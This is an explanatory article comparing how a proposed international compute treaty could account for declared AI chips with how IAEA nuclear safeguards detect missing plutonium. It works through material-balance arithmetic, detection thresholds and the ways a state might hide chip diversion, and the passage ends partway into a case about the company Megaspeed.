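# Diversion of declared AI chips to covert facilities under a compute treaty

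## Which AI chips a treaty would list, and what counts as diverting them

A compute treaty is a proposed international agreement under which states would limit the computing power used for artificial intelligence. No such treaty is in force. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote a draft treaty, article by article, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, but conceded that governments do not yet have the political will to adopt it. In August 2026, Barnett was still asking in *The Closing Window* how governments could keep the option open.

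Most proposals would begin by having each state report the AI chips it holds, with their identifiers and locations, and an international inspectorate would check the report. The reported chips make up the state's declared inventory. A state that wanted more computing power than the treaty allowed could try to remove chips from this inventory while its records still appeared to balance.

Diverting declared AI chips might be hard because chips are separate objects with serial numbers. They should therefore be easier to account for than plutonium, which nuclear inspectors often have to measure as powder or solution. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) likens a chip registry to nuclear material accountancy. Whether chips would be easier to account for depends on which chips the treaty lists and what it counts as diversion.

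### What an AI chip is, and how to add chips up

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built for the parallel arithmetic used to train and run AI models. Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs are the best-known examples. They cost tens of thousands of dollars each, according to *Topic Overview* (2026), a primer by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry.

Proposals count chips because the other ingredients of AI are hard to track. Barnett notes that the weights of the top openly released models come to about one terabyte, and that a state could probably never prove to its rivals that it had deleted every copy. Chips can't be copied like files, and training a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 of them, though the finished model runs on a cluster of only a few. Very few firms can make them. TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, and three companies produce the high-bandwidth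 memory that goes with them.

Scher and colleagues define AI chips as circuits designed primarily for AI computations, plus hardware that could effectively be repurposed for AI. They leave the precise wording to an annex. They admit that no clear line separates AI chips from other advanced chips, and rely instead on a cluster's total computing capacity.

Comparing different chips requires a common unit, since a new chip can do several times the work of an old one. The usual unit is the H100-equivalent, the computing power of one Nvidia H100, which was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a public database, divides the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second by the H100's figure, then multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 comes out at about 2.3, so a million TPUv7s count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Scher and colleagues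 instead use 16-bit operations and set the unit at 989 trillion per second. The choice seldom matters much, because halving the number of bits usually doubles a chip's peak speed, but a treaty would have to fix one rule. Both methods measure theoretical peak performance, which can differ from performance on real workloads.

An inspector would count chips, but the harm from missing chips depends on their total computing power, measured in H100-equivalents. A hundred missing chips of the newest generation are therefore a bigger problem than a hundred missing H100s.

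Epoch AI estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, of which about 16 million were operating. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the total. Epoch AI also estimates that OpenAI used roughly 1.7 million that year, and that a laboratory with one million could run dozens of GPT-4-scale training runs at once. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, estimate that 72% of the computing power added since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, and they report that new capacity is doubling every nine months. Most of the first declaration would therefore come from a handful of corporate asset registers, and the list would quickly go out of date.

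### What states would have to declare

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for verifying or enforcing AI agreements and finds a registry of chip locations in seven of them. Two proposals describe the duties in enough detail to use.

The earlier one is in an appendix to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023). Baker offers it to demonstrate that methods from nuclear arms control could work for chips, and explicitly not as a policy suggestion. States would ensure that every cutting-edge AI chip on their territory carries a unique identifier. They would report the existence, location, technical specifications and identifier of each chip to an international organisation, and would also report the machines that make chips. They would keep data-center-quality chips only in production facilities, data centers, storage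 facilities and elimination facilities (where operators destroy old chips), or in transit between them for a limited time. This last duty matters for accounting because finding a chip anywhere else would be evidence of a violation.

Scher and colleagues' draft defines a "covered chip cluster" as any set of connected or co-located chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents. States would have 120 days to find all of these clusters, move them into declared and monitored facilities, and submit a register. The register would list the chips' location, type, quantity, interconnections, and serial numbers or other unique identifiers "where available". States would update it at least every 90 days. Before moving any chips, they would give 14 days' notice and wait for approval, and inspectors could watch the move.

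Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so nearly all private owners fall below the threshold. A university department with two eight-chip H100 servers in a building is exactly at the limit and declares nothing. If it installs a third server, it must register all 24 chips. Scher and colleagues chose the number partly by calculating what an undeclared cluster could do. At realistic but optimistic efficiency, 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10<sup>22</sup> operations, the level at which their draft starts to monitor training, and two years to reach 10<sup>24</sup>, where it prohibits training.

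Two details of this draft weaken the comparison with a stock of numbered objects. Identifiers are required only "where available", so some declared chips may have no usable identifier, and inspectors could count those chips but not tell them apart. The register can also go 90 days between updates, so it may be out of date.

### Why track chips and not buildings

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue against relying on inspectors to search for data centers. Engineers are getting better at splitting one training run across distant sites, so a run that needs 100,000 H100s might use twenty clusters of 5,000. Each cluster would draw about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes, and a state could probably hide a cluster of that size. Data centers are also a poor proxy for what the treaty restricts. More than 80% of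 data center power went to work other than AI at the time, so inspectors would demand entry to many sensitive sites with no AI chips inside. The chips, by contrast, come from fewer than twenty factories.

There is some evidence that small data centers are harder to detect by satellite than large ones. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a satellite-image classifier that detected every data center in its sample above 10 megawatts (about 10,000 H100-equivalents) and missed all four below. Four is a small sample, but the physical explanation is convincing. A large site needs conspicuous cooling towers, whereas a hundred H100-equivalents fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning.

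Scher and Thiergart say a state could hide clusters "if they have the chips to begin with". The list is meant to make that condition hard to meet, but it can do so only for the chips on it. Barnett expects tracking new production to be considerably easier than tracking chips that firms have already sold. Smuggled chips, chips stockpiled before signing, and chips in secret military sites may never be declared. Scher and Thiergart recommend that inspectors watch both chips and data centers.

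### One chip from factory to destruction

An AI chip starts in a fabrication plant, and other firms may make its memory, package the parts together, test the result and mount it in a server. Scher and colleagues would start tracking at fabrication. The first record would be the plant's own output figure, which could understate how many chips it made. Baker would check that figure by putting instruments on the production machines, comparing it with the plant's purchases of materials, and permanently monitoring the gates.

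A carrier then takes custody. The shipping record could be wrong about how many chips left or where they went, so Baker proposes cameras throughout the journey and inspections at the receiving site. The data center operator there takes over and enters each chip in the register. The simplest false record at this stage is an entry for a chip that is not in the rack. To check for this, an inspector would draw a random sample of identifiers and ask the operator to produce those chips. The operator might claim that the chips have just shipped out, so Baker also proposes a minimum holding period between receiving a chip and sending it on.

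When an operator takes a chip out of service and stores it, custody may pass to a warehouse. A stored chip draws no power and sends no data, so the measurements that reveal a working cluster cannot detect it, and someone has to inspect it in person.

Chips sent for repair are hard to track. Baker's list of permitted places does not include repair shops, and the draft by Scher and colleagues has no separate procedure for repairs. A faulty chip might go back to its manufacturer, perhaps abroad, and be replaced by one with a different identifier. The record could be false about whether the chip was faulty or about which chip was shipped. The draft by Scher and colleagues does remove much of the temptation to falsely declare chips dead, because broken, defective and surplus chips stay on the list and count as working until the inspectorate has certified their destruction.

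Destruction is the last stage at which an operator could falsify a chip's record, by certifying that it had melted chips it still held. Baker proposes that inspectors attend the destruction and leave surveillance equipment running. Alternatively, operators could store old chips until they were too obsolete to be worth stealing.

Matching paperwork is weaker evidence under a treaty than in a commercial audit. In ordinary trade, the buyer and seller have opposed interests, so a buyer who receives 90 chips will not sign for 100. A state trying to deceive inspectors might control the sender, the carrier and the recipient, and all three could report the same false number.

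### What counts as diversion

Diversion is the undisclosed removal of declared chips to a place or use that the treaty does not allow. The chip must have been on the list and must physically leave its declared location. A move is undisclosed if the inspectorate received no report of it or a false one. An operator who moves a chip to another declared data center and forgets to report it has broken a reporting rule but has not diverted the chip, because the treaty allows that destination.

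Secret production does not meet the first condition, because the chips were never declared. If a factory makes 1,000 chips and reports 900, comparing the declared records with the physical inventory will not reveal the other 100. It would be diversion if the factory reported all 1,000 and 100 of them then disappeared in transit.

Buying chips that nobody declared is not diversion under a treaty either. People who study export controls use "diversion" more broadly, for restricted goods that reach a forbidden buyer. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit trade, uses it that way for the rerouting of Nvidia chips through Southeast Asia. It also found that Chinese universities and research institutes had obtained at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, through uncredentialed companies between July 2025 and January 2026. Those purchases evaded American export rules,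 but nobody diverted the chips in the sense that matters for treaty accounting, because they were on no treaty inventory.

Misusing declared chips without moving them is not diversion. An operator who secretly runs a prohibited training job on declared chips in a declared building has violated the treaty, but a perfect count of the building would find every chip present. For this reason, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) separates the task of accounting for how known data centers use their chips from the task of establishing that no one has hidden data centers or hidden collections of chips. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) similarly separates unauthorised training from unauthorised data centers.

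This literature covers diversion less than related topics. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) argues that an evader who wanted untracked chips would need large-scale smuggling or fabrication. Koopmanschap and Barten reason that once inspectors control new production, they need to search for hidden facilities only when a state joins. Both conclusions hold only if declared chips stay at their registered locations.

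Remote rental is a harder case, but it is not diversion. If a company in a state outside the treaty rents time on declared chips over the internet, the computing power has in effect gone abroad, but the chips have not moved. Scher and colleagues point out that such chips would remain under monitoring, and they expect owners of small clusters to move their chips into larger monitored sites and use them remotely. If the tenant does something forbidden, or the treaty bans renting to outsiders altogether, the rental would be misuse in place, which only checks on how the chips run could catch.

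Theft is a harder case. If a criminal gang steals 200 declared chips from a warehouse and sells them without the government's knowledge, this meets the definition of diversion, because declared chips have gone somewhere forbidden and the inspectorate has had no report. It seems right to count it, since the chips are missing and can be used by whoever ends up with them, regardless of who took them. Whether the state has cheated is a separate question. Baker notes that enforcement requires knowing who committed a violation, and suggests that security requirements along the supply chain, together with records that tie each loss to a particular facility, owner and host state, would plausibly be enough to find out. If the government discovers the theft and reports it truthfully, the event becomes a declared loss, but a state that had taken the chips itself could file the same report.

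That false report is one of several ways a state might conceal a diversion. It could report working chips as failed, or report chips as lost, stolen or destroyed when it still has them, so that its records match the chips left at the declared site. It could leave dummy hardware in the racks so that the site appears to match the records. Or it could remove a few chips at a time over months or years and count on each shortfall passing for a clerical error.

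## How nuclear inspectors decide that material is missing

Nuclear inspectors have long dealt with shortfalls that might be clerical errors, measurement errors or theft. Most of this experience belongs to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks whether states keep their declared nuclear material in peaceful use. It calls these checks safeguards. The current edition of its *Safeguards Glossary*, published in 2022, contains the definitions its inspectors use and much of the arithmetic.

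### The material balance

The operator of a nuclear plant divides it into "material balance areas", zones in which people can measure whatever enters, leaves or stays. At intervals the operator takes stock of everything in the zone. Annual stocktaking is standard at reprocessing plants, which dissolve spent reactor fuel and separate out the plutonium. The operator then does a subtraction:

MUF = opening inventory + receipts − shipments − closing inventory

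MUF stands for "material unaccounted for". The first three terms on the right give the book inventory, the amount that should be present according to the records. The closing inventory is the physical inventory, the amount the operator finds. "Receipts" covers every recorded increase and "shipments" every recorded decrease, including material the plant discards as waste.

Suppose a zone opens the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 8,000 kg and ships 7,900 kg, so the book inventory is 600 kg. If the operator finds 570 kg, the material unaccounted for (MUF) is 30 kg. If the operator finds 610 kg, MUF is −10 kg, an apparent gain. Reprocessing doesn't create plutonium, so a negative figure means at least one measurement was wrong, and it gives some idea of how far to trust the positive figures.

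Each year's closing inventory becomes the next year's opening inventory. The next balance therefore starts from the lower stock, and an unexplained loss no longer appears in it. For this reason, the IAEA also adds up material unaccounted for (MUF) over successive periods and looks for trends.

### Why an honest plant rarely gets zero

In a plant that handles powder, liquid or gas, the IAEA expects material unaccounted for (MUF) to differ from zero even when nobody has taken anything, mainly because of measurement error. Suppose 8,000 kg of plutonium arrives in 100 batches of 80 kg, and each measurement is off by about 1%, or 0.8 kg. If the errors are random, they partly cancel, and the total is off by only about 8 kg. If the error is systematic, as when the instrument always reads 1% high, the total is off by 80 kg. Repeating the measurements reduces random error but not systematic error.

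Some material also stays in the equipment. Powder sticks to surfaces and settles in cracks and corners, and solution leaves deposits inside pipes. The IAEA calls this hold-up. Operators recover part of it when they change filters or clean equipment, but plutonium that has plated onto the walls of fixed pipes may stay there until somebody dismantles the plant. Until then the operator has to estimate the amount from a model, which is less certain than an ordinary measurement. Hold-up can accumulate from year to year, as it did at a fuel plant in Tokai, Japan.

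Scrap and waste are harder to measure accurately. The IAEA publishes the uncertainty it expects when different kinds of plant close their material balances, using values that date from the 1970s. The figure is 0.2% for uranium enrichment, 0.5% for making plutonium fuel and 1% for plutonium reprocessing, but 4% for a scrap store and 25% for a waste store. Even 4% may be too low for some scrap. *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* (Lyman, 2005) reports a measurement precision of 10 to 50% for heavily contaminated plutonium scrap, because moisture and light elements produce extra neutrons that distort the readings.

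Some plutonium is lost to radioactive decay. The isotope plutonium-241 has a half-life of 14.35 years, so a store loses nearly 5% of it each year as it decays into americium. The operator has to record this as a loss, and if the estimate of the isotopic mix is slightly wrong, the recorded loss will be too.

### How much, how soon and how surely

An inspectorate has to decide how large a loss it wants to detect. The IAEA uses the significant quantity, the approximate amount of material from which a state might be able to make a nuclear explosive. This amount allows for losses during manufacture and is different from a critical mass. It is 8 kg for plutonium and 25 kg of the isotope uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium, which is uranium containing at least 20% uranium-235.

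Inspectors also have to detect the loss before the state can use the material. The IAEA estimates how long the state would need to turn each kind of material into finished metal components. It assumes the worst case, in which the workshops exist, the staff have practised with dummy components, and the non-nuclear parts of the bomb are ready. The 2001 edition of the IAEA's glossary lists the matching timeliness goals, which are target times for detecting a diversion.

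| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make weapon components | Timeliness goal (2001) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| Pure plutonium compounds, such as oxide | 8 kg | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| Highly enriched uranium metal | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| Plutonium in spent fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

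The goals roughly follow the manufacturing times, except for plutonium metal. A state that removed the metal just after an inspection could have its components ready about three weeks before the month was up.

The IAEA once applied the same goals everywhere, but by 2001 it allowed longer detection times for states that it had concluded had no undeclared material or activities. It now writes a separate safeguards plan for each state, with performance targets such as a required probability of detecting the loss of one significant quantity within a given period. The quantities and manufacturing times in the table are the same in the 2001 and 2022 editions.

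No check is certain to work, so the IAEA also chooses a detection probability, which is the chance that a check raises an alarm when material is missing, and a false alarm probability, which is the chance that it raises one when nothing is missing. In 2001 the IAEA planned inspections using detection probabilities of 90% ("high") and 20% ("low"), and usually set the false alarm probability at 5% or less. The current IAEA Safeguards Glossary lists 20%, 50% and 90% as common detection probabilities for planning samples, and gives 1% as an example of a false alarm probability.

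Inspectors have good reason to want few false alarms, because each one requires an investigation and, if it becomes public, puts an innocent state under suspicion of building a bomb. In the 1970s, an advisory group chose 90 to 95% detection and 5% false alarms. Lyman thinks this balance is wrong. He argues that since the attacks of September 2001, people have accepted far more sensitive security checks at airports, along with the false alarms they produce. His argument has force for a weapon's worth of plutonium, but a plutonium discrepancy can take years to resolve, whereas an airport can clear a traveller in minutes.

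### Where to set the alarm

Suppose that nothing is missing. MUF will still vary from one period to the next, scattering around zero in a bell curve. Its typical spread is the standard deviation, which the IAEA writes as σ<sub>MUF</sub>. If the errors in the four terms of the balance are independent, their variances add up:

σ<sub>MUF</sub><sup>2</sup> = σ<sub>opening</sub><sup>2</sup> + σ<sub>receipts</sub><sup>2</sup> + σ<sub>shipments</sub><sup>2</sup> + σ<sub>closing</sub><sup>2</sup>

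The inspectorate picks a threshold and raises an alarm whenever MUF exceeds it. On a bell curve, 5% of results lie more than 1.645 standard deviations above the centre, so a threshold of 1.645σ<sub>MUF</sub> gives a false alarm probability of 5%.

Next, suppose that a state has removed an amount L and left the records alone. The bell curve keeps its shape but moves up, so that its centre is at L. Some results will still fall below the threshold, because measurement errors happen to hide part of the loss. For 95% of results to land above the threshold, the centre has to be another 1.645 standard deviations beyond it:

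L = 1.645σ<sub>MUF</sub> + 1.645σ<sub>MUF</sub> = 3.29σ<sub>MUF</sub>

The smallest loss that this test detects 95% of the time is 3.29 standard deviations. A loss equal to the threshold triggers the alarm only half the time.

A lower threshold catches smaller losses but causes more false alarms. The IAEA often sets limits at two or three standard deviations on both sides of zero, which also catches suspicious gains. A plant with no real loss or gain falls outside the two-sigma limits about 4.6% of the time and outside the three-sigma limits about 0.3% of the time. Reducing both missed losses and false alarms requires a smaller σ<sub>MUF</sub>, through better measurements or less material per balance.

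### A plant that could lose 33 bombs' worth

For example, a reprocessing plant might handle 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and close its balance annually with the 1% uncertainty that the IAEA expects. The standard deviation of material unaccounted for (MUF) would then be 1% of 8,000 kg, or 80 kg. The alarm threshold for a 5% false alarm rate would be 1.645 × 80, or about 132 kg. Inspectors would have a 95% chance of detecting a loss of 3.29 × 80, or about 263 kg, which is 33 significant quantities.

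| Plutonium removed in the year | Chance that MUF exceeds 132 kg |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| 8 kg (one significant quantity) | 6% |
| 80 kg | 26% |
| 132 kg | 50% |
| 200 kg | 80% |
| 263 kg | 95% |

The second row shows that removing 8 kg of plutonium, enough for a bomb, raises the chance of an alarm only from 5% to 6%, so the test hardly distinguishes that loss from no loss. Lowering the false alarm rate to 1% raises the threshold to 186 kg and the loss that inspectors would catch 95% of the time to about 318 kg. Catching an 8 kg loss under the original probabilities would require a standard deviation of about 2.4 kg, or 0.03% of the plant's throughput, which is 33 times smaller than the expected 1%.

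Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology described this problem in *Are IAEA Safeguards on Bulk-Handling Facilities Effective?*, a 1990 paper for the Nuclear Control Institute. According to Lyman, Miller used the example of Japan's Rokkasho plant, which was designed to reprocess 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year. Using the same 1% uncertainty and factor of 3.29, Miller calculated that a loss would have to reach 246 kg of plutonium, more than 30 significant quantities, before inspectors could detect it with 95% confidence. His figure is slightly below 263 kg because it implies a plutonium throughput of about 7.5 tonnes a year.

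Miller concluded that the IAEA could not meet its own detection goals at large plants that handle plutonium in loose form. He thought this mattered because the goals were a reasonable test of whether safeguards worked, and because a strict international standard would push national authorities to keep accounts good enough to deter theft by plant insiders.

The IAEA had already partly conceded this point by using, for a time, a relaxed target called the "accountancy verification goal", which was set at what existing measurements could detect at a given plant. Lyman reports that this target was missing from the inspection criteria the IAEA revised in 1991 and from the 2001 glossary. Dropping it did not improve the measurements. Some people saw its removal as a tightening of standards, since it left the significant quantity as the only target, but Lyman suspected that it hid an embarrassing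 number.

A separate complaint is that the significant quantities themselves are too large. Slides by Nuclear Policy 101 (2025) call them "overly generous". If a competent designer needs much less than 8 kg, inspectors who aim to detect a loss of 8 kg may miss a weapon's worth even at a small plant. At the 8-tonne plant, a smaller figure would make almost no difference, because the annual balance can't detect a loss of even 8 kg.

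### More frequent balances, seals and cameras

One of the IAEA's two main ways of dealing with the problem is to close the balance more often. In what it calls near-real-time accountancy, the operator keeps detailed, continually updated records of what each container and piece of equipment holds, including the uncertainty of every figure. The operator gives inspectors access to these records almost immediately. If nobody can measure a vessel's contents during operation, the operator must estimate them by a documented method.

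More frequent balances help because less material passes through the plant between them. If the 8-tonne plant drew up a balance every month, each would cover about 667 kg. A 1% uncertainty on that is 6.7 kg, and the loss that inspectors would catch 95% of the time would fall to about 22 kg, slightly under three significant quantities.

More frequent balances help only up to a point, because the plant is never empty. Suppose it always has 500 kg of plutonium in its tanks and pipes, and the operator measures this stock to within 1%, or 5 kg, at the start and end of each period. If those two errors are independent, together they add about 7 kg of uncertainty however short the period is. The detectable loss is then about 32 kg with monthly balances and 24 kg with weekly ones. Frequent testing also produces more false alarms. With twelve independent monthly tests, each with a 5% false-alarm rate,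 an honest plant has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm a year. A patient state could also take a small amount each month, so statisticians have developed sequential tests that evaluate many balances together.

Opinion in 1990 was divided on how effective such methods could be. Jim Lovett, a former IAEA official, was optimistic in a talk that the American Physical Society's *Physics and Society* (1990) printed as "International Safeguards for Reprocessing Can be Effective". The IAEA Bulletin (1990) noted that plants were automating to cut costs and protect workers from radiation, and that remote handling might make the material harder for inspectors to reach and check.

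A later accident gives some reason for caution about frequent accounting. In 2001, officials from the British company BNFL and from Euratom, the European safeguards authority, described near-real-time accountancy as "fully operational" at the Thorp reprocessing plant at Sellafield. In 2005, the public learned that a pipe at the plant had been leaking for months. According to Lyman, the leak released 83 cubic metres of solution containing about 190 kg of plutonium, or nearly 24 significant quantities. The accountants noticed the problem before the safety staff did, through an anomaly in the shipper/receiver difference, which is the gap between the amount a sender declares and the amount the recipient measures. But by then the leak was eight months old, and confirming the cause took another month. BNFL then explained that its accounting system was not designed to track material in anything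 close to real time. Nobody was hiding the loss, which should have made it easier to find than a diversion.

The IAEA's other response is to supplement measurement. Inspectors seal containers and doors so they can tell whether anyone has opened them, and install cameras to record movements. The IAEA calls these methods containment and surveillance. It describes accountancy as fundamental and these methods as "important complementary measures", and Nuclear Engineering International ranks them the same way.

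Seals can save inspectors a lot of work. Many power reactors now run for as long as 18 months between refuellings, and inspectors can't examine fuel inside a running core. If the seal from the last inspection is intact, they carry the previous inventory forward and check the fuel when the core is next opened.

Seals and cameras weaken Miller's criticism, since his 246 kg figure is for accountancy alone. Someone who walked out with a can of plutonium oxide might break a seal or appear on camera long before the annual balance. But a seal is of little use on solution that has to keep flowing, and a camera that films a waste drum leaving the building can't show how much plutonium is inside. The detection probability of a camera system is also much harder to calculate than that of a material balance. An inspectorate that depends on cameras at a large plant may well have good protection, but it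 can't put a figure like 95% on it with the same confidence.

### Fuel stores, where inspectors count

Everything so far concerns bulk material, which is liquid, gas or powder that the operator has to measure. At most reactors and in fuel stores, the material is in item form, as separate, identifiable objects. An inspector there checks that each object on a list is present and intact.

At facilities that handle nuclear material as countable items, material unaccounted for (MUF) should be zero. The IAEA treats any other result as a sign of a problem that inspectors should investigate, though it may be only an accounting mistake. It applies the statistical test of MUF only to plants that handle material in bulk.

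Missing material is much easier to detect when inspectors can count items, as in a spent fuel pond, than when they have to measure material in bulk. By Lyman's figures, about two spent fuel assemblies from a pressurised-water reactor, the most common type, contain one significant quantity of plutonium. Each assembly is a dangerously radioactive bundle of fuel rods about four metres long. If the list has 1,000 assemblies and the pond holds 998, an inspector who counts them all will find the shortfall, and would find it just as reliably in a pond five times the size. The 1,000 assemblies contain about 500 significant quantities of plutonium, so once a reprocessing plant has dissolved them, a 1% error in measuring the plutonium amounts to five significant quantities.

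Item accounting depends on labels as well as on counting. Fuel pellets are solid and can be counted, but the IAEA treats a large number of them as bulk material if they have no individual identities. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues allows for chips whose identifiers nobody could read, and those chips would lose part of the advantage of item accounting.

Counting spent fuel assemblies also doesn't measure the plutonium inside them. Reactor operators calculate that amount from records of how the reactor ran. The first direct measurement may come only when a reprocessing plant dissolves the fuel, and the result often differs from the calculation. Until then, the plutonium figure in the accounts can be somewhat wrong even when the number of assemblies is exactly right.

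Inspectors also can't assume that the object in the pond is the one on the list. A state might replace a real assembly with a dummy. Inspectors check for this by looking into the water with a viewing device, since fuel that has been in a reactor gives off a faint blue glow, called Cerenkov radiation, and a dummy doesn't. A state might also borrow assemblies from another reactor of the same type during an inspection, so that inspectors count them twice. The IAEA checks for this by inspecting both sites at the same time, or nearly so.

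### Records that balance when the material is gone

The MUF test detects losses that appear in the records. In diversion into MUF, as the IAEA calls it, the state removes material, keeps truthful accounts and hopes that σ<sub>MUF</sub> is large enough to explain the gap. The state can instead falsify the accounts. If it takes 50 kg of plutonium out of storage cans and keeps reporting the cans as full, the reported closing inventory is 50 kg too high and the operator's MUF shows no loss.

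Inspectors can detect this only by measuring the cans independently. They measure a random sample, compare each result with the operator's figure and scale up the differences to the whole store. They can then recalculate MUF from their own measurements, which in this example should come to about 50 kg.

False entries elsewhere in the balance can have the same effect. An operator who overstates the plutonium in discarded waste raises the recorded shipments and so lowers MUF. The IAEA calls entries that could serve this purpose "MUF tuners" and lists waste, discards and radioactive losses among them. Inspectors try to verify these entries separately and watch how they change over time. An operator whose discards grow whenever MUF would otherwise be high would need to explain the pattern.

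When an inspector's measurement of a can or a fuel assembly falls significantly short of the declared amount, the IAEA calls the shortfall a defect and puts it in one of three classes. In a gross defect, all or most of the material is missing, as with an empty can or a dummy assembly. In a partial defect, part of the material is missing, as when someone has taken half the rods from an assembly. In a bias defect, only a small fraction is missing.

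Inspectors need different instruments for different classes. A state that wants to remove 8 kg of plutonium from a store of 400 cans, each holding 2 kg, could empty four cans, take half the contents of eight, or take 2% (40 grams) from each of 200.

An inspector can easily recognise any of the four empty cans by testing it, but testing five cans at random gives only about a 5% chance of picking at least one of them. It makes more sense to run a quick test on many cans, such as checking that each one emits the right kind of radiation. The IAEA has a sampling formula for deciding how many to test.

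Five random cans will include at least one of the 200 slightly short cans 97% of the time, but a quick radiation test would not reveal the shortage. To detect a 2% shortage in a single can, at the same 95% detection and 5% false alarm rates as before, the inspector needs a measurement whose standard deviation is at most 0.6%, or about 12 grams. That may require weighing the can and sending a sample of its contents to a laboratory, so inspectors usually reserve their most precise measurements for a few cans and use faster methods on the rest.

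## Balancing the books for chips, and how many missing chips should raise an alarm

A chip inspectorate could use nearly the same subtraction as a nuclear one. Chips leave a stock in more ways than plutonium does, so the balance has more terms:

opening stock + arrivals − transfers − failures − losses − eliminations − chips found = inventory difference

Arrivals come from a factory or another site, and transfers go to another declared site. Failures are chips the operator writes off as broken. Losses are chips it reports as lost, stolen or accidentally destroyed, and eliminations are chips it destroys under the treaty's procedure. The terms before "chips found" together give the book inventory.

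Suppose a site opens the year with 100,000 chips, receives 20,000 and transfers 5,000. It also reports 2,000 failures, 100 losses and 2,900 eliminations. The book inventory is then 110,000. If inspectors find 109,996 chips, the inventory difference is 4.

The operator has to enter each departing chip under only one heading. Otherwise, a chip that breaks in March and is shredded in June would be counted twice. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would remove the failures term, because broken chips stay on its list until the inspectorate certifies their destruction.

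### Where the uncertainty goes

Counting adds very little error. Suppose a technician with a barcode scanner misses or double-counts one chip in 10,000, at random. Over 110,000 chips, the standard deviation is about 3 chips. Under the rule that inspectors apply to plutonium (95% detection, 5% false alarms), the smallest loss they could reliably detect would be about 11 chips. If they could only measure the stock to within 1%, as at a reprocessing plant, the smallest detectable loss would be about 3,600 chips. Inspectors can also rescan a doubtful rack, but they can't remeasure a solution that has already flowed into the next tank.

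The remaining uncertainty is in the removals that the state reports. Suppose the state in the example moves 1,000 chips to a hidden building and leaves its books alone. The difference jumps from 4 to 1,004, and inspectors notice at once. If it also reports those 1,000 chips as broken, reported failures rise from 2,000 to 3,000 and the book inventory falls to 109,000. Inspectors find 108,996 chips, and the difference is 4 again. In general:

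inventory difference = chips diverted − false removals reported + counting error

A state that reports one false removal for each chip it takes will always show a difference close to zero. Inspectors can object only if they know that 3,000 failures is too many, and they have no grounds to if they know only that between 1% and 4% of chips fail in a year.

Nuclear operators can also falsify their records so that no material appears unaccounted for, but this is harder to do and to defend. At a plant that handles plutonium as powder or solution, honest measurement errors scatter the result around zero, so a long run of perfect zeros would look suspicious. Plutonium also doesn't break as chips do, and apart from radioactive decay, which can be calculated, all of it must still exist somewhere. An operator who exaggerates the plutonium in its waste can expect inspectors to ask for the drums, whereas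 a chip reported as stolen leaves them nothing to measure. An honest chip operator should also have close to zero chips unaccounted for, so a zero doesn't help inspectors distinguish an honest operator from a careful cheat.

### Four premises

The argument that chips are easier to account for than plutonium has four premises:

1. The opening declaration is complete.
2. Inspectors can count each chip.
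3. Inspectors can check each chip's identity.
4. Inspectors can witness each removal.

Chips left out of the opening declaration appear in neither the book inventory nor the physical inventory, so the difference between the two can be zero however many of these chips a state holds. Baker argues that a chip at an undeclared location must either have come from secret production or have been moved there from a declared location, and that inspectors could watch for both. This assumes that the state reported all its existing chips when it joined, since a chip it bought before the treaty and never reported would have arrived by neither route.

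Nuclear history suggests that the worst violations of a chip treaty with excellent accounts would involve chips that were never entered in them. Baker found no case of a state trying to divert a significant quantity from a plant under the IAEA's comprehensive safeguards. Iraq and Yugoslavia planned to do so but never carried it out. The same system repeatedly failed to detect undeclared facilities. The IAEA has investigated such facilities in four states, and in three (Syria, North Korea and Iran) it learned of the facilities mainly or entirely from intelligence agencies. Good accounting may have deterred states from diverting declared material, or working outside the system may have been easier. Either explanation supports the same prediction for chips.

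If inspectors can't count each chip, the physical inventory becomes an estimate and measurement error returns. This could happen if an operator refused to open crates, so that inspectors had to count crates and trust the labels. The treaty also has to define what counts as one chip. Each Nvidia Blackwell chip has two pieces of silicon in a single package, so two honest people could report totals that differ by a factor of two.

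If inspectors can't check chips' identities, a state can divert chips without changing the count by replacing them with dummies or with real chips of an older model. For example, if it replaces 1,000 chips rated at 2.3 H100-equivalents each with 1,000 H100s, the inventory difference is zero even though 1,300 H100-equivalents are missing.

If inspectors can't witness removals, false reports can keep the books balanced despite real diversions, as in the example of the 1,000 "broken" chips. Baker's random checks of listed identifiers don't catch this, because chips the state has written off are no longer on the list. Baker thinks a combination of random inspections, controls on production and a waiting period before destruction would have at least a 90% chance of detecting each attempted violation. That estimate seems plausible for the routes he considers (secret production and diversion from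 data centers, storage, transit and elimination facilities), but he doesn't include false reports of breakage or theft.

Chips are easier to count and identify than plutonium powder. Checking that a declaration is complete is no easier for chips, since a state can leave either one off. Inspectors may find it harder to witness removals of chips, because chips wear out and get replaced, often in large numbers.

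### The Megaspeed discrepancy

Reporters have drawn up a rough balance of this kind for Megaspeed, a Singapore-registered company that rents out Nvidia chips in data centers in Malaysia and Indonesia. Its customers include the Chinese company Alibaba. As Thairath Online explains, American rules allow Chinese companies to rent such chips outside China. American officials are investigating whether Megaspeed helped move some of the chips into China, which the rules forbid.

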